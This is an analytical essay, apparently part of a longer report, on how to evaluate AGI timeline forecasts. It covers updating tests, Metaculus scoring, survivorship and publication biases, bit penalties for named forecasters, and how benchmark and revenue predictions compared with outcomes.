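However, these movements combine many people's forecasts. The general AI question had about 1,500 forecasters in early 2025 and 1,800 by October, and each forecast stands until the forecaster changes it. Some of the movement may come from new people joining and some from old forecasts that nobody has revisited.

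### Checking for bias before AI arrives

A rational forecaster can't know in advance which way their probability will move. If they expected to say 70% next year, they should say 70% now. This applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, but not to the median date, which moves later whenever nothing happens.

Even for a fixed date, the rule is easy to misapply. The invented forecast made at the end of 2026 gave 55% to arrival by the end of 2030. It included a 10% chance that AI would arrive in 2027, which would raise that probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower it to 50%. The weighted average is 55%, so the forecaster expected no drift. But as long as AI hasn't arrived, outsiders see only the declining probabilities that an honest forecaster would report: 55%, 50%, 36%, 18% and finally zero.

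A fair check therefore first subtracts the effect of time passing without the event. If the forecaster says 60% at the end of 2027, when waiting alone would have given 50%, their new evidence raised the forecast by ten points. In other years, new evidence should sometimes lower it. Someone who finds new reasons every year that exactly offset the lost probability is probably protecting the forecast.

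Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a test that also covers how much a forecaster moves. Let π be the probability at each time. They measure uncertainty by π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in π and adding up the squares. For a rational forecaster, the two match on average:

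expected Σ(πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)² = expected fall in π(1 − π)

In their example, someone watches two fair coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, and it falls to zero by the end. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16 either way. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the drop in uncertainty. A person whose forecast swings back and forth without becoming more certain has too much movement, and one who becomes certain with hardly any movement has too little.

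Applied to one forecaster, though, this test is very weak. Starting from 50%, a rational person has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower that limit to 2.69. A swing of 20 percentage points adds only 0.04, so it would take 68 such swings to exceed even the lower limit, and Kokotajlo's published history has fewer than twenty entries. A single record with very little movement can't fail the test, because the person may have had a small chance of big news that never came.

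Forecasters of AGI are in that position. If the invented forecaster reaches the end of 2030 and AGI has not arrived, their movement totals about 0.09 while their uncertainty has fallen by 0.25, even though they did nothing wrong. The large movements occur when AGI arrives, such as 0.72 if it arrives in 2030. Until then, every record comes from the cases with less movement, so it will tend to show too little movement for the fall in uncertainty.

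The published histories also mostly give medians, which are hard to test on their own. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values, however large its swings, is enough to show that someone is irrational unless the tester also knows how uncertain they were, and medians have the same problem. A ten-year swing is much stronger evidence of irrationality from someone who was sure of the date to within two years than from someone who was unsure to within fifty. Kokotajlo and Lifland could make their histories much easier to test by reporting, at every update, their probability of AGI by the same few dates.

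Random errors in reported beliefs can make a rational forecaster appear to overreact. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applied both kinds of test to AI agents, describes this effect. If an error makes one report too high, the change before it looks too large and the next change tends to go the other way. Numbers from tweets and workshop surveys are likely to contain many such errors.

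The test has more power with many forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters are similar, they probably react too much to one more benchmark result and too little to real breakthroughs.

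### Which version to score

If AGI arrives in the middle of 2029, Kokotajlo's 2018 forecast will be off by about forty years and his April 2026 forecast will be almost exactly right. Scoring only the last forecast rewards people for waiting until the answer is obvious, but if only the first one counts, people are penalized for starting early and get no credit for learning.

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over time, so each version of a forecast counts in proportion to how long it stood. In its worked example, a question is open for five days and resolves to yes. The forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then gives 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. On a scale where 50% scores zero and certainty in the right answer scores 100, the daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, and the average is 27. Metaculus says that averaging encourages people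 to keep their forecasts current, whereas scoring a single forecast works well when everyone makes theirs at the same time.

Metaculus also calculates "spot" scores, which use only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. For the weakly general AI question, that moment was 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened. This spot score compares people on equal information, but it leaves out nearly everyone who has forecast since.

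This question is scheduled to close in 2200, and the time after an early resolution counts as zero, so scores on it will be tiny. If the system arrives in August 2028, even someone with a perfect forecast from the first day would get less than 5% of the maximum score. The ranking would stay the same, since everyone's score shrinks by the same factor.

Silence is a bigger problem for comparisons. Suppose Fay gives 20% to arrival by 2030 for three years and then 60% for three years, while Gus gives no forecast for the first three years and 60% for the last three. If AI arrives by 2030, Fay averages −53 and Gus +13 on the Metaculus scale, even though their forecasts were the same whenever both had one. It is fairer to compare them only over the periods when both had a forecast.

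For Kokotajlo and Lifland, scoring would start in 2021, when their median dates for AGI were 31 years apart. By April 2026 the gap was about four years. If AGI arrives around 2030, most of Kokotajlo's advantage will come from forecasts the two made before 2024, and a score based only on their latest forecasts would leave that out.

### Taking credit when the crowd moves

A crowd's forecast sometimes moves towards a dissenter's view, and the dissenter may want credit before the event happens. In April 2022, after Metaculus's median for weakly general AI had come forward by about five years, Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters on Twitter for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether a prediction of Metaculus's forecast three years later would be saner. In May, DeepMind released Gato, a single AI system that could play games and handle language, and the median came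 forward again, but Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't updated.

In the LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) objected that Yudkowsky was implying a record he didn't have. Jotto999 argued that a real record needs clearly defined forecasts, registered in advance and stated as probabilities, and enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Yudkowsky had declined to give a probability distribution, saying that putting numbers on his intuitions might make them worse and that naming years could harm people's mental health. He conceded, though, that his behaviour suggested a median "well before 2050".

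In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that his April tweet had implicitly predicted another drop within three years, and that one had come within a month. A commenter called artifex answered that this prediction was far too easy. Because the median was so volatile, artifex gave an 80% chance that it would move five years earlier within three years and an 85% chance that it would move five years later. Both happened, as the median for general AI moved from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later back to 2038.

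Yudkowsky's complaint is sound in principle, because if he could tell which way the crowd's forecast would move, the crowd was making a mistake. But to show that he could, he would have had to say in advance, repeatedly, whether the crowd's probability for a fixed date would rise or fall.

Kokotajlo partly defended Yudkowsky. He thought Metaculus should have updated earlier, since Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. But David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, said he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to build one system that did both games and language, as the criteria required. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. He was largely updating on the wording of the question, and hardly conceding Yudkowsky's view of AGI.

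Even if a crowd moves towards a critic's forecast for the right reasons, the move may not vindicate the critic. Suppose a crowd gives AI by 2030 a 20% chance, a critic gives it 50%, and the crowd then moves to 35%. Both original forecasts were wrong by 15 points if judged against the crowd's new number. The critic deserves credit only if the crowd moves more than halfway to the critic's number, and should lose that credit if the crowd later moves back, as Metaculus's did in 2025. This comparison is possible only if the critic gave a number.

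Yudkowsky had also claimed to have done better than the economist Robin Hanson in an old debate about whether a small group's AI could suddenly take over the world. Zack Davis, another commenter, agreed that Hanson had been wrong to expect AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned to use ordinary writing first. But Davis added that judging afterwards whose worldview made events less surprising is too subjective to count as a track record. Christiano thought that Hanson's timelines looked especially bad, but that Yudkowsky's idea of a small group also looked bad, since AI projects now cost billions of dollars.

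Kokotajlo distinguished between making better forecasts and having a better track record, which neither side had done consistently. He believed his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but he didn't claim a better track record, because most of the AGI questions hadn't resolved. He thought outsiders who didn't know the field well could reasonably trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

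## What do the forecasts already on record show?

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI for more than sixty years, and many of the dates they named have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines* lists this prediction under 1985. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

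Several websites now collect such failures. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 by 30 people, including six by Elon Musk. Only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts successes. It has settled five forecasts, and the only correct one was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's claim that it would soon write 90% of code. In *2025 in ai predictions*, the blogger jessicata judged nine of eleven predictions about 2025 to be at least mostly false, and eight of those nine had expected too much of AI.

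These lists are weak evidence that people who predict AI expect it too soon, because the lists would look much the same if the people with short timelines were the best forecasters.

### Only short deadlines can expire

At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, the organisers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers of the 123 people who voted. Six chose "within 10 years", three chose 11 to 25 years, fourteen chose 26 to 50 years, fifty chose more than 50 years, and fifty chose "never".

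If no such machine exists at the end of 2026, the six people who chose ten years are wrong. The next three have until 2031. Only the machine's arrival could show that the last hundred were wrong. A tally of this audience today would therefore show six wrong forecasts, all too early, regardless of who understood AI best. If the machine arrived in 2030, the six would have been wrong by about fourteen years, and the people who chose more than fifty years by at least twenty-six.

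Likewise, no list compiled before AGI arrives can include a forecast of 2060 as a miss, however poor the reasoning behind it. Keenable's list includes two pessimists because events could prove them wrong sooner. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, underestimated chess programs, which went on to improve. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, expected the deep-learning era to end by 2020, but it continued.

The lists also leave out most of the correct predictions. If AGI didn't arrive by 2025, everyone who expected that in 2015 was right, but few of them wrote it down. jessicata concedes that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI soon.

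In a list of missed deadlines, a miss of a few months also counts the same as one of several decades. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He wrote that readers would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. Simon forecast twenty years, and more than sixty have already passed.

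Some graders also treat probabilities as deadlines. For example, jessicata marked as false a 60% prediction that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in 2025. The log score penalty for that miss is 1.3 bits, and a calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions fail about four times in ten.

A worse case involves Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In 2011 he said his most likely year for human-level AI was around 2025, with significant probability on the years around 2018. AGIRecord's *legg-2011* entry lists his "predicted arrival" as 2018 and marks him incorrect because 2018 passed. It grades him on one of the earliest years he thought plausible, seven years before his most likely year.

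### Questions that close only on arrival

Metaculus's questions about when something will happen have the opposite bias. They normally stay open until the event happens, so events that happen early enter the record first.

In 2021, the site had 41 AI questions that asked for a date, seven of which had resolved. Six resolved earlier than the crowd had predicted, five of them before the crowd's 25% date. These seven alone don't show that forecasters badly underestimate AI, because the crowd's median date was still in the future for 34 of the 41 questions, and any of those that had resolved must have resolved early. Four of the seven resolutions came from that group.

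A fairer count includes all 41 questions and asks how many the crowd had expected to resolve by then. (The crowd's forecast here is the one that stood a quarter of the way through each question's life.)

| Crowd's probability of resolution by then | Questions | Expected resolutions | Actual resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
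| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

Seven is within the expected range, but near the bottom of it. The crowd gave eleven of the questions at least a 25% chance and expected about six to eight of those to resolve, but four did. So the data suggest, if anything, that AI arrived slightly later than the crowd expected, although they had seemed to show it arriving early.

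The evidence is weak, partly because a question can stay unresolved after the event has happened. Commenters argued that one of the five questions in the "at least 75%" row should already have resolved. The person who wrote many of the AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks but had not done so eighteen months later.

Questions with a fixed deadline avoid this bias, because they close whether the event happens or not. In 41 resolved "will this happen by that date?" questions, the crowd expected about 17 of the events to happen, and 11 did. A calibrated crowd would see a result that low only about 2.5% of the time if the questions were independent, but they weren't, since a slow year for AI affects many of them at once. The questions also all ran for less than a year, half of them for no more than 77 days, which makes them poor evidence about AGI.

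Sixteen other questions had numerical answers, such as the number of machines that would reach a certain speed. Eight results showed faster or less safe progress than the crowd expected and eight showed the reverse, so the crowd did not lean in either direction. But 14 of the 16 fell outside the range the crowd had given a 50% chance, which makes overconfidence its main fault on these questions.

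### Who makes public predictions

A sample of public predictions would be skewed even if every deadline had passed. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a much stronger motive to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer the more alarming book. People are also more likely to state a belief they think others don't share, so very short and very long timelines are both overrepresented. And people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to join it and become experts in it.

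Other biases come from the way collectors record predictions. Kurzweil bet Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. One well-known collection recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's. It also contained several estimates of exactly 70 years, because someone had asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never, and the collectors had kept only the first of these answers. AI Impacts also imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect AI in different decades. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others have no reason to.

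These biases should be weaker in surveys, which ask everyone the same questions and don't require a striking opinion. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements and estimated, very roughly, that the median date in the statements was less than a decade earlier. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives a larger estimate, around two decades, for samples drawn from optimistic groups.

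A poll from the time of Minsky's prediction suggests that the famous failures are unrepresentative. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists working in or near AI how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. In the figures that Müller and Bostrom reprint, none chose five years, 1% chose ten and 17% chose twenty. The published figures add up to only 62%, so some answers are missing. Minsky's well-known prediction of three to eight years would have put him at the extreme edge of that group.

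Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey of four groups of experts shows the bias from optimistic groups. Among people who had attended AGI conferences, 65% replied, and their median date was 2040, compared with 29% and 2050 for the 100 most-cited AI authors. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and the median for the whole survey was also 2040.

### Scoring forecasts that gave probabilities

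A better approach is to take forecasts that gave probabilities, whether or not a deadline has passed, and penalize each one for the probability it put on the years up to the end of 2026. The table below shows the results for eleven such forecasts, assuming none of the milestones has arrived.

Not everyone accepts that assumption. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% of the 103 researchers in an October 2026 Cybernews poll said AGI already exists. If they are right, the rows with the loosest milestones need a different calculation, based on the probability each forecaster gave to the year of arrival.

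"By 2022" here means by the end of 2022. If a forecaster gave probabilities for dates before and after the end of 2026, the probability by the end of 2026 is read off a straight line between them. If the forecaster's earliest date is after 2026, the probability for that date is an upper limit on the probability by the end of 2026.

The oldest forecast is the hardest to score because it gives no percentages. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If "surprised" means a 5% to 10% chance for each of those two periods, and the rest is spread evenly over the years between, his forecast implies about an 80% chance of arrival by the end of 2026.

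Legg gave more detail. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he gave a most likely year of 2025 for roughly human-level AGI, a mean of 2028, and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. Two years later he said that his distribution was log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. In such a distribution, the mode and the mean determine the median. Counting from the start of 2010, his mode was 15 years away and his mean 18, so

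median = (mode × mean²)^(1/3) = (15 × 18²)^(1/3) ≈ 16.9 years

That puts his median almost exactly at the end of 2026. As a check, the narrowest range containing 90% of this curve is 2018 to 2037, very close to the one he gave. The curve gives less than a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2018, the year AGIRecord used to mark his forecast as failed. In 2025 Legg put the chance of AGI within three years at 50%, so his view had changed very little in sixteen years.

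Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A straight line between the first two points gives a 19% chance by the end of 2026, and the same method gives 13% for the most-cited authors alone.

Several of the other forecasts concern transformative AI, which Convergence Analysis, an AI safety group, defines loosely as AI able to change society as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did. Its review of published timelines includes the following forecasts:

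- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the 2021 forecast that Lifland later quoted to describe his own view at the time, with more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Spreading 10% evenly over the first fifteen years gives about 4% by the end of 2026, or slightly more if "more than 10%" meant 12% or 15%.
- Ajeya Cotra gave it 15% by 2030 in 2022, two years after her Bio Anchors report.
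- AI Impacts' 2022 survey had a 10% date of 2029 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI).
- The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 89 superforecasters in 2022 whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe by 2030 that AGI exists. Their median answer was 1%.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* attributes to Cotra's 2020 report about an 8% chance that the computing power needed for transformative AI would be attainable by 2030. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record on short-range questions, averaged the forecasts of eight members and got a 10% chance of AGI by 2026, 31% by 2030 and 50% by 2041. The group defines AGI as a system that can pass a demanding Turing test, in which the judges try to unmask it and its human competitors are unusually knowledgeable.

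The last forecast is Kokotajlo's, from February 2024, a date the AI Futures Project confirmed. He listed probabilities "off the top of my head" for AGI arriving in each year: 15% each for 2024, 2025 and 2026, 10% for 2027, 5% each for 2028 and 2029, 3% for 2030, and 2% for each year from 2031 to 2035. When another user asked whether he really thought there was a 15% chance of AGI in 2024, he said yes.

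| Forecast | Milestone | Probability stated | Spent by the end of 2026 | Charge in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | None; "surprised" if before 2005 or after 2030 | About 80% (interpolated from words) | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Legg, 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | About 50% (interpolated, log-normal) | About 1.0 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, at a typical human's level | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 | 19% (interpolated) | 0.30 |
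| Cotra, 2020 | Computing power for transformative AI attainable | About 8% by 2030 | Up to 8% | Up to 0.12 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | Over 10% by 2036 | About 4% (interpolated) | 0.06 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | HLMI | 10% by 2029 | Up to 10% | Up to 0.15 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom believes AGI exists | 1% by 2030 | Up to 1% | Up to 0.01 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030 | Up to 15% | Up to 0.23 |
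| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Passing a demanding Turing test | 10% by 2026 | 10% | 0.15 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027 | Up to 10% | Up to 0.15 |
| Kokotajlo, February 2024 | AGI | 15% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 45% | 0.86 |

The 2023 survey figures come from Grace and colleagues. The 10% date for full automation of labour was 2037, so that forecast's penalty is also below 0.15 bits. The table omits the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2024 because their 50% dates for HLMI show only that they placed less than half of their probability on dates that have already passed.

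Most of the charges are small. Eight of the eleven are 0.30 bits or less, which reduces the odds on a forecast by less than a fifth. Even Kokotajlo's 0.86 bits favours someone who gave those three years no probability over him by only 1.8 to 1. If AGI still hasn't arrived at the end of 2035, his charge will have risen to only about 2.2 bits, because he left 22% of his probability for later years or never. His 80% date will still be in the future then.

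Few of the forecasts have passed a percentile date that the forecaster stated. The 10% date in Müller and Bostrom's survey passed in 2022, and Samotsvety's passes at the end of 2026. If forecasts are calibrated, their 10% dates pass before the event nine times in ten, so neither date is strong evidence against its forecast. Legg's median is passing about now, but he never stated it, and it depends on the log-normal curve. Kokotajlo's median falls in the middle of 2027. The clearest example of a median that has passed comes from the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of 1,099 members of the American public, where the median guess was that AGI would arrive in two years.

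Predictions stated with near certainty score far worse. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure". If "for sure" means 99%, his penalty for a miss at the end of 2026 is 6.6 bits, more than all the penalties in the table combined. jessicata also quotes David Patterson as saying in 2025 that there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026. Taken literally, that prediction gets an infinite penalty if it is wrong.

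### Why the table is not a ranking

The table can't show which of these people is the best forecaster, partly because their forecasts have run for different lengths of time. Legg's has run for seventeen years and Kokotajlo's for only three, and by 2024 Kokotajlo already knew that AGI had not arrived in the previous fourteen years.

Legg's charge looks slightly worse than Kokotajlo's, but the order reverses over the years that both forecasts cover. Legg's curve gives about a 29% chance of arrival before 2024 and 50% by the end of 2026. Given no arrival before 2024, it therefore gives 30% to the next three years:

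(0.50 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.30

Kokotajlo gave a 45% probability to arrival in those years. His penalty for them is 0.86 bits and Legg's is 0.51, so Legg's 2009 forecast has scored better so far than Kokotajlo's from 2024. An arrival in 2027 would change the scores again.

The milestones also differ too much for the forecasts to be ranked. Cotra's 2020 figure is about whether enough computing power for transformative AI would be attainable, which could happen before anyone builds it. The superforecasters were predicting one philosopher's opinion. A machine as good as a typical person at most professions could arrive years before one that is better than everyone at every task, so two forecasters may agree completely even if one gave the first machine a higher probability than the other gave the second. Some forecasts also assume that no disaster happens. Müller and Bostrom's respondents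 had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and Legg assumed that nothing crazy, such as a nuclear war, would happen.

Forecasts are much easier to compare when people forecast the same thing at the same time. In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil each gave a median estimate of how many years it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

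None of these medians has passed, so scoring the forecasters requires an assumption about the shape of their distributions. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the penalty in bits is the time elapsed divided by the median, because the probability of no arrival halves over each period as long as the median. About 3.1 years had passed by the end of 2026, so if the milestone had not arrived by then, the penalty is 0.78 bits for Kokotajlo, 0.24 for Cotra and 0.08 for Erdil. The resulting likelihood ratio is only about 1.6 to 1 in favour of Erdil over Kokotajlo, although their medians were 36 years apart.

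## Do forecasts of nearer events show which camp judges better?

Each year that passes without the predicted AI arriving provides little evidence about whether short or long timelines are more accurate. To get evidence faster, graders score the same forecasters on proxy questions, which ask about nearer events, such as next year's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or a company's revenue. Many of these questions have come due. If people with short timelines answered them better, that would be some reason to trust their arrival dates too.

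*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 AI Impacts survey, pointed out that many of the survey's milestones had forecast dates within the next decade and would therefore give evidence about how reliable individual experts were. It also gave a reason to doubt expert forecasts. In a long study of political predictions, experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolations.

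### Forecasts made between 2016 and 2022

The 2016 survey covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and winning the World Series of Poker. Researchers estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In February 2023, an analyst checked the median answers. He allowed a year for the laboratories to do the work, so he scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey. The researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by the end of that period, and he judged that ten were.

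The table compares the researchers' Brier score with some alternatives. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Researchers' median answers | 0.21 |
| 28% on every task | 0.22 |
| 50% on every task | 0.25 |
| Researchers' answers, with every date 1.5 times further away | 0.26 |
| Researchers' answers, with every date 1.5 times nearer | 0.29 |
| 10%, 50% or 90% picked at random for each task | 0.36 |

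The researchers easily beat random answers, and they would have done worse if they had expected everything much sooner or much later. But nine tasks out of 32 is 28%, and someone who gave 28% to every task would have scored almost as well. So the researchers were good at judging the overall pace, and barely any good at judging which tasks would come first. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing and programming, and more slowly at games and robotics. (The scoring is a bit harsh on them, because it rounded most of their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%.)

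With so few tasks, one disputed judgement changes the result. The analyst decided that AI could not yet write a high school essay that would get high marks. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released at about that time, arguably could, and counting it would have raised the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.24. The researchers also lost points because they had expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds early. It had not, possibly because no laboratory had seriously tried.

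These researchers' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061. So a group can expect human-level AI to be decades away and still forecast the next six years well.

Later forecasts mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In mid-2022, AI Impacts asked researchers about similar tasks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected it to take years before AI could write a high school history essay, or answer easily googled questions better than an expert. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also describes forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran on benchmark scores. The contestants underestimated progress in 2021 and 2023, and AI experts underestimated it by even more.

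The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded its 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, four of which were about what AI systems could do. The probabilities below come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and show how likely each group thought the eventual outcome was.

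| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

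Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among climate experts. The experts in each field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

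Participants in both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But typical individuals didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

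Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI's progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, much shorter timelines than those of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. The respondents' median forecasts for five benchmarks were as follows.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
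|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

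Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The FrontierMath forecast looks more impressive than it was, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% soon after the survey began. The same people also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models during the year. They gave 60% to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so these forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving 50% to each.

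LEAP's experts have longer timelines, and their benchmark forecasts have been much too low. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% for that year. Todd reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025, in line with Epoch AI's figure, to 94% by September 2026.

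Todd is a useful case because he leans towards short timelines and published his own errors. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That August he joined LEAP and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts but far below the actual score. For the five forecasts he reviewed, three outcomes fell within his stated ranges and two were well above them.

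The programming forecasts failed even faster. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd says the best score was already 53% by the end of 2025. Both scores are far above the forecast for 2026, but the set had only 15 problems, so they represent five and eight solved problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The jump to five was therefore smaller than it looks in percentages.

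One miss in Todd's review is smaller than he suggests. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task an AI system completes 80% of the time. Todd writes that most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026 and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute dates the measurement to 8 May, when METR posted 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. LEAP's survey was still open then. Its end-of-year medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, so AI had passed only the public's. Still, the experts and superforecasters expected the horizon to take more than eight months to rise from 1.5 hours to those levels, and most of that rise took less than three weeks.

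Mathematics may turn out to be the largest miss. Todd cites the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof and may take years to do so. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, so his penalty is 3.8 bits if the proof holds. The 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) did better on a looser question. They gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

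### Revenue, jobs and the economy

Benchmark scores can rise without anyone finding AI more useful, so forecasts of real-world effects are a separate check. Forecasters underestimated revenue as well. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on old data for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to that figure gives a forecast of about $22 billion, still too low.

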